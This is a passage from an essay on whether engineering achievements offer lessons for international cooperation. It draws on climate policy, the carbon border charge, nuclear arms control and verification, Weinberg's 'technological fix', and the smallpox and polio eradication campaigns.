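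The engineering therefore depended on politics, but passing a national law is easier than agreeing a treaty. The German parliament could raise electricity bills by law, just as Congress could fund Apollo. It did not need India's consent, and India still benefited from the lower technology prices that resulted. German voters paid for part of a global public good for reasons that included jobs and opposition to nuclear power as well as the climate.

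### Technology or agreements?

Projections of warming have fallen since 2015, though the size of the fall depends on the starting point. The draft Antalya pact in the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) declares that the Paris Agreement "is working". It compares the more than 4°C that some projections showed before Paris with about 2.6°C now. This exaggerates the progress, because only the second figure assumes that countries keep all their pledges.

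UNEP's 2025 press release, reprinted as Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, starts from projected warming of 3 to 3.5°C, which gives a fall of 0.4 to 0.9°C. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses governments' policies, estimated in 2015 that existing policies alone, without pledges, would lead to 3.6°C of warming. By 2025 its estimate was 2.6°C. A fall of half a degree to one degree is a reasonable summary, and a large improvement for ten years.

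*By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering warming projections and encouraging renewable energy. UNEP is part of the system that runs the climate talks, so it has some interest in that conclusion. The agreement may well have helped by giving governments a deadline for announcing targets and by persuading investors that climate policy would last.

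However, most of the fall in the cost of solar power came before the Paris Agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused it. Solar and wind power then grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to UNEP text reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Texas, whose leaders have often opposed climate regulation, generates more wind power than any other American state. American emissions fell after 2005 although the country never joined Kyoto, largely because cheap natural gas replaced coal.

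The pledges have had a modest effect. In 2025 UNEP's projection of warming if countries keep their pledges fell by 0.3°C, to between 2.3 and 2.5°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the fall to a change of method, says the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C, and concludes that the new pledges have "barely moved the needle". A year later the projection was back at 2.6°C.

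National policies have a mixed record, though a better one than pledges. In 2024 a team writing in *Science* examined 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries over two decades, looking for sudden large drops in emissions, and found 63 successful cases. Most combined several measures, often including a carbon price. The method would miss policies that worked slowly, as subsidies for solar power did.

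Most of the credit therefore belongs to cheaper technology and the national policies that lowered its cost. No one can say exactly how much, because governments might have subsidized less without climate talks. Germany, for example, had accepted a demanding target under the EU's plan for meeting Kyoto before its solar law succeeded.

Cheap solar power has also done least where emissions are hardest to cut. Cement, steel, aviation and cattle together produce a large share of emissions, and the clean alternatives usually cost more. A country that acts alone in those industries still pays more than it gets back.

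### Adding a penalty

Nordhaus proposed a climate club in 2015 as an answer to the failure of Kyoto. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price, a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea in a model of 15 world regions. Without a tariff, almost no region had a reason to cooperate. With a minimum price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in most regions. At $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff was too weak to hold a large club together, because staying out saved too much money.

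The model leaves out retaliation, and a tariff on all goods would break the usual rules of world trade. In 2022 the G7, a group of rich democracies, backed a "Climate Club" that formally opened in 2023. Its members discuss how to make cleaner steel and cement, but the club has no common carbon price and no penalty for outsiders.

The EU has gone further with its carbon border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. European factories need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. From January 2026, importers also owe a charge for the emissions from producing the steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity they bring in. Suppose a permit costs €75 and making a tonne of foreign steel released two tonnes of carbon dioxide. The importer would owe €150 for that steel once the EU has finished phasing in the charge in 2034. If the exporting country had already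 charged €25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer would deduct €50 and pay €100.

Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, the charge falls on dirty products rather than uncooperative countries. A clean steel mill in a country with no climate policy pays little, and leaving the Paris Agreement does not raise the charge. The EU presents the charge as protection for its own factories, which might otherwise lose business to competitors that pollute for free. Nordhaus had warned that charges on the carbon in imports would be complicated and too weak to bring countries into a climate club, since most emissions come from goods and services that never cross a border.

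Developing countries see the charge as another cost imposed by the countries that caused climate change, because the EU keeps the revenue. Chatterjee and Kung list it among the grievances that many of them raised at Antalya. The United States has also objected, and it is hard to penalize a country that can impose a larger penalty in return. In August 2025, in a trade deal made under the threat of American tariffs, the EU promised to seek more flexibility for American exporters.

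The charge has probably had some effect on countries that depend more on European customers. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a national emissions market. Its government would rather collect a carbon price itself than let Brussels collect it, even if it cared nothing about the climate. The effect is weaker in India, which uses most of its steel at home. An Indian company can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest to Indian builders without reducing its emissions.

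## The attempt to control nuclear weapons

A country that promises to give up its nuclear weapons can hide some in a tunnel. Power stations are harder to hide, so climate negotiators can estimate what each country emits. Governments have worried about hidden weapons since 1946, when the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control.

The attempt to control nuclear weapons is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between building something and agreeing on it, because the technology, the years and several of the people were the same. Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, shaped the control plan more than anyone else. The committee that reviewed it included Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, and Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led the government's wartime science. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb less than three years after Groves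 took command, while the control plan failed within about a year.

### From Oppenheimer's plan to Baruch's

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants how to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group, which also included the physicist Oppenheimer and three company executives. They wrote what historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

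In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors. A country needs much the same mines and factories for nuclear power as for bombs, so it could do most of the work legally and then switch to making bombs. They estimated that a single gaseous diffusion plant like the one at Oak Ridge would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Inspectors would also struggle to find a new kind of factory if its inventors had kept the design secret.

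The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority instead. It would own or lease the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for. The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. It was a clever technical design for reducing how much trust governments needed.

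The five consultants started with very different views and agreed after a month of study, and they thought that others who studied the facts would agree too. But all five were Americans advising their own government. A Soviet physicist could accept everything they wrote about uranium and still ask why the United States should keep its bombs while the Authority took over Soviet mines. The consultants had also required that, if the plan collapsed, a nation such as the United States would still be relatively secure compared with any other.

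President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted Moscow. Baruch insisted on it. In his speech of June 14, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators and said that no country should be able to veto it. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the control system was working.

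Baruch told the delegates that they would find out whether people could produce "the miracle of peace", as they had produced "the miracle of the atom". He credited the atom to science and skill but thought peace would depend on will and faith, and he did not argue that one miracle made the other likely. He called the problem "more of ethics than of physics".

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, and only then discuss how to make sure everyone complied. He also refused to give up the veto.

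### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Each government was asking the other to give up its protection first. The United States was bringing its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union had no bomb, and most members of the United Nations sided with the Americans, so the veto was its main protection there. The Department of Energy history says that neither side showed any willingness to change its position in the following six months. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

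At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals still had to pass the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. On paper, the two sides were closer than their speeches suggested. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*,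 judge that the failure had more causes than were needed to produce it. They also caution that this is one case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is inexact because the project had far more money and people than the control plan, which had a few dozen officials at most. But Groves could turn extra money into progress, while extra negotiators could have helped Baruch only by changing what Stalin or Truman wanted.

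### Limits that each side could check

Governments later agreed on narrower limits. The table lists the main nuclear treaties and the year each was signed or opened for signature.

| Treaty | Limit | Main means of checking | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Fallout, satellites | In force |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No nuclear weapons in orbit | Tracking of satellites | In force |
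| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | No new nuclear-armed states | Inspections of civilian plants | In force |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Freeze on long-range missile launchers | Satellites | Expired 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Few defenses against missiles | Satellites | US left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections, satellites | US left in 2019 |
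| START I, 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | Inspections, satellites | Expired 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Inspections, satellites | Expired 2026 |

Kennedy had wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Explosions in the air spread radioactive dust that aircraft could collect far from the test site, but an underground explosion might leave only a tremor, which seismologists could not always distinguish from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept three at most. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and settled the rest in less than two weeks. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race, and the United States carried out more tests after it than before. France and China did not sign and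 tested in the air for years afterward.

Seismologists have since become much better at recognizing tests. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, while an explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the two produce different patterns of waves. In 1996 governments completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests and began building a worldwide network of monitoring stations. The treaty has not taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

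The organization that runs the network says it can identify explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. *The End of New START and What's Next?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the network detected two far smaller events, 12 seconds apart, on June 22, 2020, more than 100 kilometers from China's old test site. American officials say that China tested a bomb and muffled the shock. The organization says it cannot determine the cause from its data, and it cannot send inspectors until the treaty takes effect. Better instruments have narrowed the dispute to very small explosions but have not ended it.

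Satellites did more for arms control agreements than any other invention. From 1960 American satellites photographed Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union soon had its own. Missile silos are large and take many months to build, so analysts could count them from space. In the 1972 agreements, the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide missiles from them. One of these, the ABM Treaty, also restricted the giant radars that a missile defense needs. In 1983 American analysts spotted the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty prohibited it. Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down.

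Analysts could not see how many warheads a missile carried. SALT I limited launchers, so the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile, and the world's total number of warheads kept rising until 1986. The engineers who built the bomb had not faced this problem, because uranium atoms do not change their behavior in response to plans.

The Outer Space Treaty was easier to keep. A bomb in orbit is harder to aim and control than a missile in a silo, so neither side gave up much by promising not to put one there. This is the kind of treaty Downs and his colleagues had in mind when they argued that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. The treaty has come under strain since 2024, when the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied this but vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed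 the ban.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Arms races are wasteful, because two rivals that both double their forces end up no safer and much poorer. Rivals are usually thought to keep racing because each fears the other would cheat on an agreement to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this explanation is incomplete, since a country that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. They argue that governments refuse because inspectors who can see whether a country is cheating can also see its weaknesses, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off.

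In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. Without a deal, the first state arms, and the watcher may respond by arming too or by attacking. A deal saves both of them those costs, and the watcher can use part of the saving to reward the other state for staying unarmed. Ignoring a small discount for time, the deal can survive secret cheating only if:

(p + q(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

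Here p is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and q is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total saving from the deal, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if it were caught, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, because the watcher withdraws the reward if it detects the effort or if the new weapons appear. The right side is the cheater's expected gain.

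Suppose a state that secretly tries to build a banned weapon has a 20 percent chance of finishing it. The state spends 1 unit on the attempt and gains 30 if it succeeds. It loses 10 if it is caught, which always happens once the weapon is finished. Before any penalty, cheating brings an expected gain of 5, and the watcher has to detect at least 37.5 percent of unfinished efforts to make it unattractive. If the weapon brings a gain of 50 instead, the watcher has to detect 87.5 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why states find it harder to ban a decisive weapon than a minor one.

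The states can make a deal without inspections if spies and satellites can detect enough cheating. Otherwise, the first state has to open up to inspections. The watcher then also learns more about how to defeat it, and beyond some point would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the deal. Suppose that point comes when inspections detect 60 percent of cheating. If G is 30, inspections that detect between 37.5 and 60 percent would satisfy both sides. If G is 50, no level of inspection would.

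In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman therefore treat the leaking of other secrets as the main obstacle to arms control, and look for it in three historical periods.

The first case is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1990–91 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programs by 1996, but American intelligence could not be sure because Iraq had hidden so much earlier. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programs and protected him. The United States was backing plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss the danger that inspectors posed to the regime. Iraq mostly obstructed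 visits to the palaces and the Special Security Office, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies could see them under construction. Air forces were harder to limit, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France wanted inspections, and Britain refused. Its Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". Britain had promised to help defend France, and ministers feared that the French would doubt the promise if they learned of the shortages.

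In 1951, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks produced SALT I eight years later. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without sending anyone there.

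The three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it does not mean the trade-off caused 40 percent of all arming. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and governments that did not want a deal could have used the risk of spying as an excuse.

### Inspections that reveal less

Engineers can sometimes ease the trade-off between verifying a treaty and protecting military secrets. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty traveled on trucks, so satellites could lose track of them. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either. In the second round of talks the United States asked for continuous access to only one missile factory.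 It also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

The Soviet leadership also changed its mind, concluding that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev was improving relations with the West at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the sensor mattered on its own. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their shape.

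Nobody has found a comparable method for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling them, but it does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969. The Soviet government signed the convention and soon afterwards broke it with a mission-style program called Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that secretly developed germ weapons and employed tens of thousands of people.

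In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but could not prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

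Governments spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors could expose drug companies' secrets and the country's defenses against germ weapons, and would probably still miss cheating. The trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets is most severe for biological weapons, because a small weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory.

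States sometimes leave agreements, however, even when compliance can still be checked. American satellites could monitor the ABM Treaty as well in 2002 as in 1972, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it because he wanted to build missile defenses. Japan abandoned the naval treaties in the 1930s, although other countries could still count its battleships. Coe and Vaynman's theory is better at explaining which agreements states can make than why they later leave them.

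### Who has the bomb

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes the first five as nuclear-weapon states and requires them to pursue disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

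The NPT has 191 parties, and most of them benefit from it. A country has less need for a bomb if its neighbors stay unarmed, and inspectors at a civilian reactor learn few military secrets. But Kennedy's number is not a reliable estimate of how many countries would have the bomb without the treaty. He was arguing for a test ban and had reason to emphasize the danger. American military protection also gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build bombs, and American pressure stopped programs in South Korea and Taiwan. Some countries gave up weapons they already had. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991, as apartheid and the Cold War were ending.

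### How much the treaties reduced

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,200 at the start of 2025, a fall of more than 80 percent. Russia had about 5,500 of the remaining warheads, the United States 5,200 and China 600. Many of the Russian and American ones were retired and waiting for dismantlement.

The American figures suggest that treaties caused less than half of the fall. The US military stockpile fell from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to about 23,000 in 1986 as the country retired old types, before any treaty required cuts. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts. Neither signed a treaty or allowed inspections of these weapons. The American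 stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to 11,000 in 1994. About three-quarters of the reduction from the 1967 level to today's 3,700 had happened before START I entered into force in December 1994.

Treaties still contributed to the decline in warheads. The INF Treaty made some of them unnecessary before 1994, and officials already knew what START I would require. START I inspections then assured each side that the other was removing long-range missiles. Arms control may also have helped end the Cold War, since Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan built some trust by negotiating. But none of these treaties required either country to dismantle a warhead. The end of the rivalry probably explains most of the decline, though the treaties made the cuts to long-range weapons easier to trust and harder to reverse.

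The record also comes from a world in which the superpowers happened to avoid a nuclear war, so it may make their restraint look more reliable than it was.

### After New START

Russia suspended its part in New START's inspections and data exchanges in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. For the first time in decades, no binding agreement limits the American and Russian arsenals. Putin had offered to keep to the central limits while the two countries worked on a replacement. Trump turned him down, and his government wanted a new agreement that included China. A week after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did. In December there were still no negotiations, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control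 Association, which campaigns for arms control.

The 2026 NPT review conference in New York ended on May 22 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The five recognized nuclear powers did cooperate to remove from the draft specific commitments to reduce their own weapons. Russia, China and Iran also blocked a separate decision on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

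On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps toward limits. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that the conditions for formal disarmament talks did not yet exist, according to *Рябков* (2026) in the newspaper Ведомости.

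China and the United States disagree about who should go first, as Baruch and Gromyko did. China has traditionally refused to negotiate limits until the two largest nuclear powers make deep cuts, although Xi did not repeat this demand in Shenzhen. Trump told Fox News that morning that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons. He said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 American weapons in return, and called that "a hard thing to do".

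## When technology makes agreement easier or unnecessary

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who helped design the Manhattan Project's reactors and later directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought that social problems were much harder than engineering ones. He was still optimistic, because he thought engineers could often turn a social problem into a technical one and solve that. His argument is the best reply to the claim that engineering triumphs are weak evidence about politics, since it doesn't require engineers to be good at politics.

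### The technological fix

Weinberg coined the term "technological fix" in 1965 and later defined it as solving a social problem by "adroit use of technology", with little or no change in how people behave (*Beyond the Technological Fix*, 1978). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he argued that social problems are hard because many people have to change their behavior, while a technical project needs far fewer decisions. He wrote that mobilizing the Manhattan Project was relatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy.

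He gave several examples. A woman has to remember to take the birth control pill every day, but she has to decide only once to have an intrauterine device. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, wanted safer cars because redesigning a car is quicker than teaching millions of people to drive carefully. Southern California could get more water from the north of the state only by leaving less for people there, but water from the sea "deprives no one of his share". Desalination would therefore turn a problem of how to share water into a question of cost.

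Weinberg's boldest example was the hydrogen bomb. He thought the physicist Edward Teller and other weapons designers had done more to prevent war than religious leaders who spent centuries urging people to love their neighbors, because the bomb left governments with "no rational alternative to peace". Each government avoids a major war to save itself, so no treaty or change in human nature is needed.

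The eight decades without a nuclear war are some evidence for Weinberg's view. But in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line between their capitals and signed the test ban, so they evidently did not think the bomb had made agreement unnecessary. Weinberg called the peace "metastable", partly because whoever attacked first would still have a large advantage. He proposed civil defense as a remedy, but when a country prepares its people to survive a nuclear war, its rival may think it is planning to start one.

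Some of Weinberg's other ideas were worse. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) describes a letter he wrote to a White House adviser two days after the 1965 riots in Watts. He had noticed that riots seemed to happen in hot weather, so he suggested air-conditioning slum housing, and he soon put the cost at $40 million for 150,000 homes. But the riots had begun with the police's treatment of a Black motorist, in a district that was also poor and badly served. The philosopher Arne Naess later objected that technological fixes depend on describing a problem narrowly, and his criticism fits this proposal well.

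Richard Meier, a chemist turned city planner, usually favored technical solutions, but he criticized Weinberg's plan for huge nuclear complexes that would supply water, power and fertilizer to dry regions. Meier said similar projects had failed because their planners neglected laws, customs, education and marketing. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted safer cars and the polio vaccine as sensible fixes because these served values most people already held, but they doubted that poverty would be as easy to fix.

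Weinberg replied that social reforms also have bad side effects, often worse ones. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks reform is always safer, but it doesn't show that a technological fix exists for any particular problem. In 1966 he had expected huge nuclear desalination plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and they never appeared. He also thought cigarette filters were obviously better than campaigns to make people quit (Johnston 2018, *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*). Smokers compensated by drawing harder on filtered cigarettes and went on getting lung cancer.

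He had already conceded in his 1966 essay that technology "will never replace social engineering", though it could buy time. By 1978 he thought that better technology would probably stop terrorists from stealing nuclear fuel, but that stopping more countries from getting nuclear weapons would also take new political institutions.

### Four ways to help, and some ways to hurt

Engineers can make agreement easier or unnecessary in four ways:

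- They can remove the need for it. A country that can deflect an asteroid alone doesn't need a treaty, and neither do countries that build solar farms because they are cheaper than coal plants.
- They can lower the cost of cooperating, as the substitutes for CFCs did.
- They can make compliance visible, as satellites did for missile silos.
- They can create a gain that the parties can share.

Even when technology makes a deal good for both sides, their governments must still be willing to sign it. Israel now gets most of its drinking water from desalination plants, though not the nuclear-powered ones Weinberg had imagined. In 2021 Jordan, which has plenty of sunny desert and very little water, provisionally agreed to send Israel solar power in return for desalinated water. In November 2023, during the war in Gaza, Jordan refused to sign the final deal. It needed the water as much as before,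 but its public was furious with Israel.

New technology can also give countries something new to disagree about. In 1928 a team led by General Motors engineer Thomas Midgley developed CFCs to replace refrigerants that could poison people when they leaked. CFCs worked, but 59 years later governments needed a treaty to get rid of them. Inventions can also create new rivals. As solar panels became cheap, Chinese companies took over most of the market, and both the United States and the European Union put duties on their panels.

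### How the world got rid of smallpox

The more severe form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. A vaccine had existed since 1796, and by the early 1950s manufacturers could make one that did not need refrigeration. That made eradication a practical goal, but the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, rejected it in 1953. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it again in 1958 and promised 25 million doses, according to the Center for Global Development. The Assembly adopted the goal the next year but provided little money until it approved an intensified campaign beginning in January 1967. An estimated 10 to 15 million people in 44 countries caught the disease that year, according to *Smallpox eradication*, a 1977 summary of the campaign.

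The older liquid vaccine had to be used within 48 hours, while the freeze-dried version lasted a month, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*. Health workers could therefore carry it to villages without refrigerators. They also had a new two-pronged needle that held a drop of vaccine between its prongs, which a vaccinator jabbed quickly into the skin about fifteen times. The needle used much less vaccine than older methods, workers could boil and reuse it, and a volunteer could learn to use it in minutes.

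The WHO had planned to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the people in each country affected by smallpox. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, faced an outbreak and didn't have enough vaccine to do that. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, then vaccinated the people around each patient and in the places where the disease was likely to spread next. The outbreak stopped, although most people in the area were still unvaccinated. Other teams adopted this method, which they called surveillance and containment.

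The method worked because smallpox patients developed an unmistakable rash and rarely infected anyone before they fell ill, no animal carried the virus, and vaccination could still protect someone a few days after exposure. In India, health workers searched for cases house to house across the country.

In western and central Africa, 17 of 21 countries were free of smallpox within two years of the campaign's start, and Brazil had its last case in April 1971. The last person to catch the disease naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and survived. An independent commission of scientists certified the eradication in December 1979, according to a WHO exhibit on Google Arts & Culture.

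The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. The Soviet Union donated more than 80 percent of the vaccine, according to the National Library of Medicine. The United States provided almost all of the international aid for western and central Africa, according to *Smallpox and its Eradication*, the WHO's history of the campaign. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, directed the WHO's program. Both superpowers gained from the campaign, and neither had to give up anything it wanted.

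The smallpox campaign was also cheap, costing about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, or roughly $300 million in all. American health officials estimated that the United States was spending about $150 million a year to protect itself against the disease in the late 1960s. At that rate, the country could have paid for the whole campaign and recovered its money in two years.

Even so, other governments were reluctant to pay. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the WHO's history of smallpox eradication, describes repeated appeals for a few million dollars more, to which the response was "never adequate". Donated vaccine was also always in short supply. The campaign succeeded despite this free riding because it needed so little money that a few countries could provide most of the outside help.

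The smallpox eradication campaign vaccinated some people without their consent. The historian Paul Greenough found that in the campaign's last years in South Asia, some vaccinators broke into homes and vaccinated people by force.

Smallpox eradication left governments with a new disagreement. American and Russian laboratories still hold the last known stocks of the virus, and WHO members have argued for decades about whether to destroy them. Ken Alibek, a senior official of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox as a weapon in the 1980s. The virus was more dangerous by then because countries had stopped vaccinating against it.

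### Why polio is still here

In 1988 governments set out to eradicate polio by 2000. They and private donors have since spent roughly $20 billion, far more than the smallpox campaign cost, even after adjusting for inflation. Cases of wild polio have fallen by more than 99 percent, from about 350,000 a year, but the virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

WHO (2026) figures show 6 wild polio cases in 2021, then 30, 12, 99 and 52 in the next four years. In February 2026 the WHO's director-general reported a continued decline but called the progress fragile (Bukhari, *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan*, 2026). The decline did not last. By October 23 Afghanistan alone had 42 cases, twice its 2025 total, and its health authorities blamed the large-scale return of refugees from Pakistan (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Four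 of Pakistan's cases were in Bannu, a northwestern district where poor security had kept vaccinators from reaching some children (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026*, 2026).

Polio is harder to find than smallpox. It paralyzes only about one in 200 of the people it infects, so it can spread through a town before a doctor sees a case, which makes Foege's method much less effective. Children also need several doses of the oral vaccine, and the weakened virus in it can occasionally spread and become dangerous again where few people are immune. *Polio This Week* (2026), an update from the GPEI eradication campaign, listed six such cases in the Democratic Republic of Congo and six in South Sudan in one week in October.

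These difficulties do not explain why wild polio has survived only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. India had crowded cities, poor sanitation and the same vaccines, but it recorded its last wild case in January 2011. The main difference is that vaccinators can work safely in less of Afghanistan and Pakistan than of India.

The CIA made this worse in 2011, when it used a Pakistani doctor's fake hepatitis vaccination drive to try to confirm where Osama bin Laden was hiding. The next year, militant commanders in northwestern Pakistan banned polio vaccinators from areas they controlled, partly on the grounds that they might be spies. Gunmen have since killed many vaccinators and the police who guarded them. Militants had attacked health workers before 2011, but the fake drive gave their suspicions a basis in fact.

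### Three rules for technological fixes

Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar, and Richard Nelson, the economist who wrote *The Moon and the Ghetto*, published a test for technological fixes in *Nature* in 2008. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, gives their rules, which in plainer words are:

1. The technology itself must contain most of what causes the problem to go away.
2. People must be able to tell whether it works by measures that few of them dispute.
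3. Researchers should be improving a standard technology that already exists.

Vaccination passes all three rules. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports Nelson and Sarewitz's argument that vaccines work reliably even in America's "notoriously dysfunctional" health care system, because a vaccine contains almost everything that prevents the disease. Schools, insurers, doctors and parents can also coordinate because the benefit is so clear. Teaching children to read fails the test, as Nelson's earlier work on schools would suggest, and he and Sarewitz saw no compelling evidence that teachers had become better at it in a century.

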